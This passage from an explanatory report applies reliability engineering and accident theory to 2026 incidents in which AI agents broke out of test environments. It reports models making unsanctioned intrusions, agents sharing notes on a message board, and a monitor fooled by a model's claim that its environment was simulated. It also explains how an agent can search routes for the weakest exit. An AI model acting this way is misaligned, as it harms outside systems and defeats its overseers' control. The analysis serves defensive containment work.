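If the barriers aren't independent, the failure rate used for each one after the first has to be its rate when the earlier ones have already failed. Suppose a firewall lets through one intrusion in 100. A monitor might miss one intrusion in 100 on average, but one in ten of those that get past the firewall. If the model's restraint then fails half the time, all three barriers fail together one time in 2,000 (1/100 × 1/10 × 1/2).

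### The beta factor

A *common-cause failure* is one fault or mistake that defeats several barriers at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that such failures can undo the benefit of having spare components (redundancy). The nuclear industry led the work on this problem and has had a guideline on it since 1975.

The simplest model divides each barrier's failures into two groups. A share β, the *beta factor*, comes from causes that defeat every barrier together, and the remaining failures are independent. For k barriers that each fail at a rate q:

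joint failure rate = βq + [(1 − β)q]^k

If q is one in 100 and a tenth of failures share a cause, the first term is one in 1,000. With three barriers, the second term is less than one in a million, so it adds almost nothing to the total.

| Barriers | No shared causes | β = 1% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
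| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

With a beta factor of 10%, a third barrier adds little protection and a fourth adds almost none. Reducing the beta factor to 1% makes three barriers about ten times as safe. Adding more barriers while the beta factor stays at 10% could not achieve this.

The model is crude because it leaves out shared causes that can defeat only two of three barriers, which more detailed models include. Engineers have decades of failure records for pumps and valves, but there is no comparable record for the barriers around AI agents, so the 10% is an illustration.

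Shared causes of failure are especially likely in software, because every copy of a program contains the same bugs. If two safety computers run the same program on the same input, the second gives no protection against an error in that program. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta factor to software in digital control systems. It describes a common-cause failure as needing both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, so an engineer can reduce the danger by removing either.

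### What the barriers had in common in 2026

In Anthropic's tests at Irregular, the shared cause of the failures was the false belief that the environment was offline. Because of this belief, staff did not test the network, and the prompt told the model that the environment was offline. Anthropic also observes that a test range with only fictional contents can look low-risk, which may explain why nobody was watching the runs live. In August, Anthropic conceded that it had largely relied on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the environment.

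A monitor can fail for the same reason as the model it watches. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the intrusions. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the run, would have missed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package. According to Anthropic, the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and that nobody was being harmed. The same argument had weakened the model's restraint.

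Anthropic's new live monitors, which block an action before it happens, caught these behaviours reliably. The hacking filters in Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and the filters in the coding tool Claude Code would have blocked two of them. But Anthropic already knew what these intrusions looked like, so the results don't measure how often the monitors and filters would miss new ones.

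An operator can make barriers less likely to fail for the same reason by having them depend on different information. For example, a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it, but has no effect on a rule that raises an alarm at any connection to an outside address. The rule can't detect harm at a permitted address, but because the two barriers have different weaknesses, one mistake is less likely to defeat both.

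### What repetition does to a small risk

Even a very low failure rate adds up over many runs, just as it does over the steps of a single run. If q is the probability of an intrusion per run, the chance of at least one in n independent runs is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

Anthropic's July review found 6 such runs in 141,006. If q is that rate, 100,000 further runs would have about a 98.6% chance of producing at least one intrusion, and would produce about four on average. Anthropic later found a seventh run, but this ratio excludes it because it was in records outside the original 141,006.

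The calculation shows the effect of repetition, but its value of q is not an estimate for ordinary use. One reason is that the six runs were clustered. Four of them hit the same company, and counting those four as one event lowers the result to about 88%. The three events that this leaves also shared a contractor.

The rate also combines runs from very different environments. Anthropic says most of its hacking tests have no internet connection, so Claude probably had no open path to outside systems in many of the 141,006 runs. The rate would have been higher among runs with an open path. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its test, and the model took unsanctioned actions in 21% of runs.

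The rate should be lower in ordinary work. The runs were offensive exercises, which Anthropic says reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely when nobody has told Claude to attack anything. That judgement is plausible, but it doesn't include a figure for the rate.

The formula can at least show that q must be no more than about one in 10 billion to keep the chance of any intrusion over 100 million runs below 1%. Nobody could confirm a rate that low by testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in N takes about 3N runs without a failure, which here means 30 billion runs.

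Testing each barrier separately takes far fewer trials than testing them together. About 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most one in 100 for one barrier, so 900 trials across three barriers seem to establish a joint rate of one in a million, while a direct test would need 3 million. However, separate tests can't show whether a shared cause could make several barriers fail together. An operator could look for shared causes by disabling one barrier in a closed environment and checking whether the others still hold. For example, a tester could give the agent a working outside connection to a dummy server, tell the agent it is offline, and see whether the monitor still raises an alarm.

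### An agent that looks for the gap

These formulas treat a failure as an accident that happens at random, like a worn valve sticking. An agent that can't finish its task may instead try one route after another until something works. It has to get past every barrier on the route it takes, but it can choose the route. If m separate routes lead out, and r₁ to rₘ are the probabilities that each is open, the probability that at least one is open is:

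1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₘ)

Suppose ten routes lead out of a test network. Nine have three good barriers each, and each of these routes has a one-in-a-million chance of being open. The tenth, perhaps a forgotten package store, has a one-in-ten chance. An agent that tried one route at random would get out about 1% of the time, and an agent that tried all ten would get out about 10% of the time. Adding barriers to the first nine routes would barely change either figure. If the tenth route gained one independent barrier that fails one time in 100, its chance of being open would fall to one in 1,000.

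The risk therefore depends mostly on the weakest route, so averaging over all the routes is misleading. The operator also has to know that the route exists, and OpenAI did not know that its package store was one.

Repeated runs aren't independent either when the danger is an unknown flaw. Suppose a firewall has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that agents can find, and a laboratory puts 1,000 runs behind it. All the runs share the same firewall, so there is a 99% chance that no agent gets out this way and a 1% chance that nearly all of them could. The repetition formula would wrongly give a near-certain chance of an escape. An operator may see a perfect record for months and then many escapes at once. Agents that share what they find, as OpenAI's did on their message board, make this worse.

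A barrier's failure rate also depends on the model testing it, so a firewall that holds against one model can fail against its successor. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to leave its task, and to use containment that does not depend on the model's cooperation.

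### Whether adding protection prevents accidents

Sociologists and engineers have argued since the 1980s about whether enough protection can make a dangerous system safe. Perrow thought it could not if the system is both highly complex and tightly coupled. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where a small local problem, combined with operators' mistaken beliefs about the plant, quickly became a crisis. In his view, backup parts and safety devices make such a system more complex and so create new ways for it to fail.

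Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick replied by pointing to organisations that do dangerous work and rarely have accidents. They and their colleagues studied several, including air traffic control and aircraft carriers. *Organizing for Reliability* describes complex organisations that carried out risky operations under time pressure and "in the best cases were nearly error free". The researchers credited this record to habits such as constantly looking for small failures, distrusting simple explanations and letting experienced people on the spot decide. On an aircraft carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

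The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This was a hard case for Perrow, because no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. Sagan nevertheless found a series of near misses and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

One of Sagan's cases shows how a backup can add a danger. In January 1968, a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. Its crew had been watching the early-warning radar there, so that commanders could tell a broken communications line from a Soviet attack. If the bomber had hit the radar station, the station and the bomber could have stopped reporting at the same time, and commanders might have mistaken that for an attack.

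*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that Sagan's near misses could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked.

They also criticise the evidence on both sides. Perrow ranked aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most dangerous systems despite their good safety records, and manufacturing among the least dangerous even though oil refineries and chemical plants often have accidents. The high-reliability researchers chose organisations that already had good records, so their studies don't prove that the habits they observed produced those records. Air traffic control is safe largely because engineers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and enough distance between aircraft to correct a mistake.

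### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson's main objection is that both camps treat accidents as the result of failing parts. An accident can also happen when every part works as its designers specified. NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander this way during its descent in 1999. The landing legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded, as engineers expected. The software treated this signal as a landing, as its specification required, and switched off the engines too early. More reliable legs or a second copy of the software would not have prevented the loss.

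Leveson and colleagues distinguish *reliability*, which means that a part meets its specification, from *safety*, which means that no unacceptable loss occurs. Power stations of the Chernobyl design had a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures. In Leveson's view, redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. It protects against random part failures but not design errors. Removing the hazard, separating parts that don't need to be connected or simplifying the system is usually better and often cheaper.

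Redundancy can also make people less careful. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather in 1986 partly because it expected a second rubber seal to hold if the first one failed. The two seals were not independent, and the failure of the first led to the failure of the second.

### Which account fits the 2026 cases

Perrow's theory fits the Hugging Face intrusion well in some respects. Nobody had planned for agents to exchange notes through a package store, and the final steps took minutes. Small faults also combined in Anthropic's January case, covered in Muncaster (2026), *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. The command to end the run failed and internet access was open, and fixing either fault would probably have prevented the intrusion.

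Perrow's pessimism fits these cases less well. OpenAI had its first warning more than six weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face, so its staff could have intervened for most of that time. Most of Anthropic's cases began with a connection that a thorough check could have exposed. Removing the package store from the test environment also made OpenAI's system simpler, so Perrow's objection that protection adds complexity doesn't apply to that remedy.

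The high-reliability researchers explain the human part of these events better. AISI's staff stopped every run within an hour of an odd alert, but OpenAI's on-call staff found the message board in June and advised letting the run continue. Under a newer rule, OpenAI's on-call staff may end an experiment themselves, much as a sailor on an aircraft carrier may call off a landing. The carrier rule works because calling off a landing is almost always safe, and so is stopping a test.

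AI laboratories otherwise have little in common with the organisations these researchers studied. La Porte's organisations often had safety as their main purpose, and they used stable technology that their staff understood almost completely. AI developers replace their models within months, can't fully predict how the new ones will behave, and compete with one another. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems in general.

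Leveson's account covers the most cases. The firewall in the Kimi K3 test, the server in the PocketOS deletion and the scanner that ran Mythos 5's package all worked as designed. The danger came from how they were connected to other parts, and more reliable versions would have done the same thing.

Some parts did break, however, including OpenAI's package store, which had real flaws. Leveson's account is also broad enough to fit almost any past accident, so a good fit is only modest evidence that it is right. It is useful in practice because it leads an operator to look for connections to remove before adding another protection. In the hospital, giving the calendar a separate account removes the known route altogether, while a monitor on the staff directory would sometimes miss an intruder.
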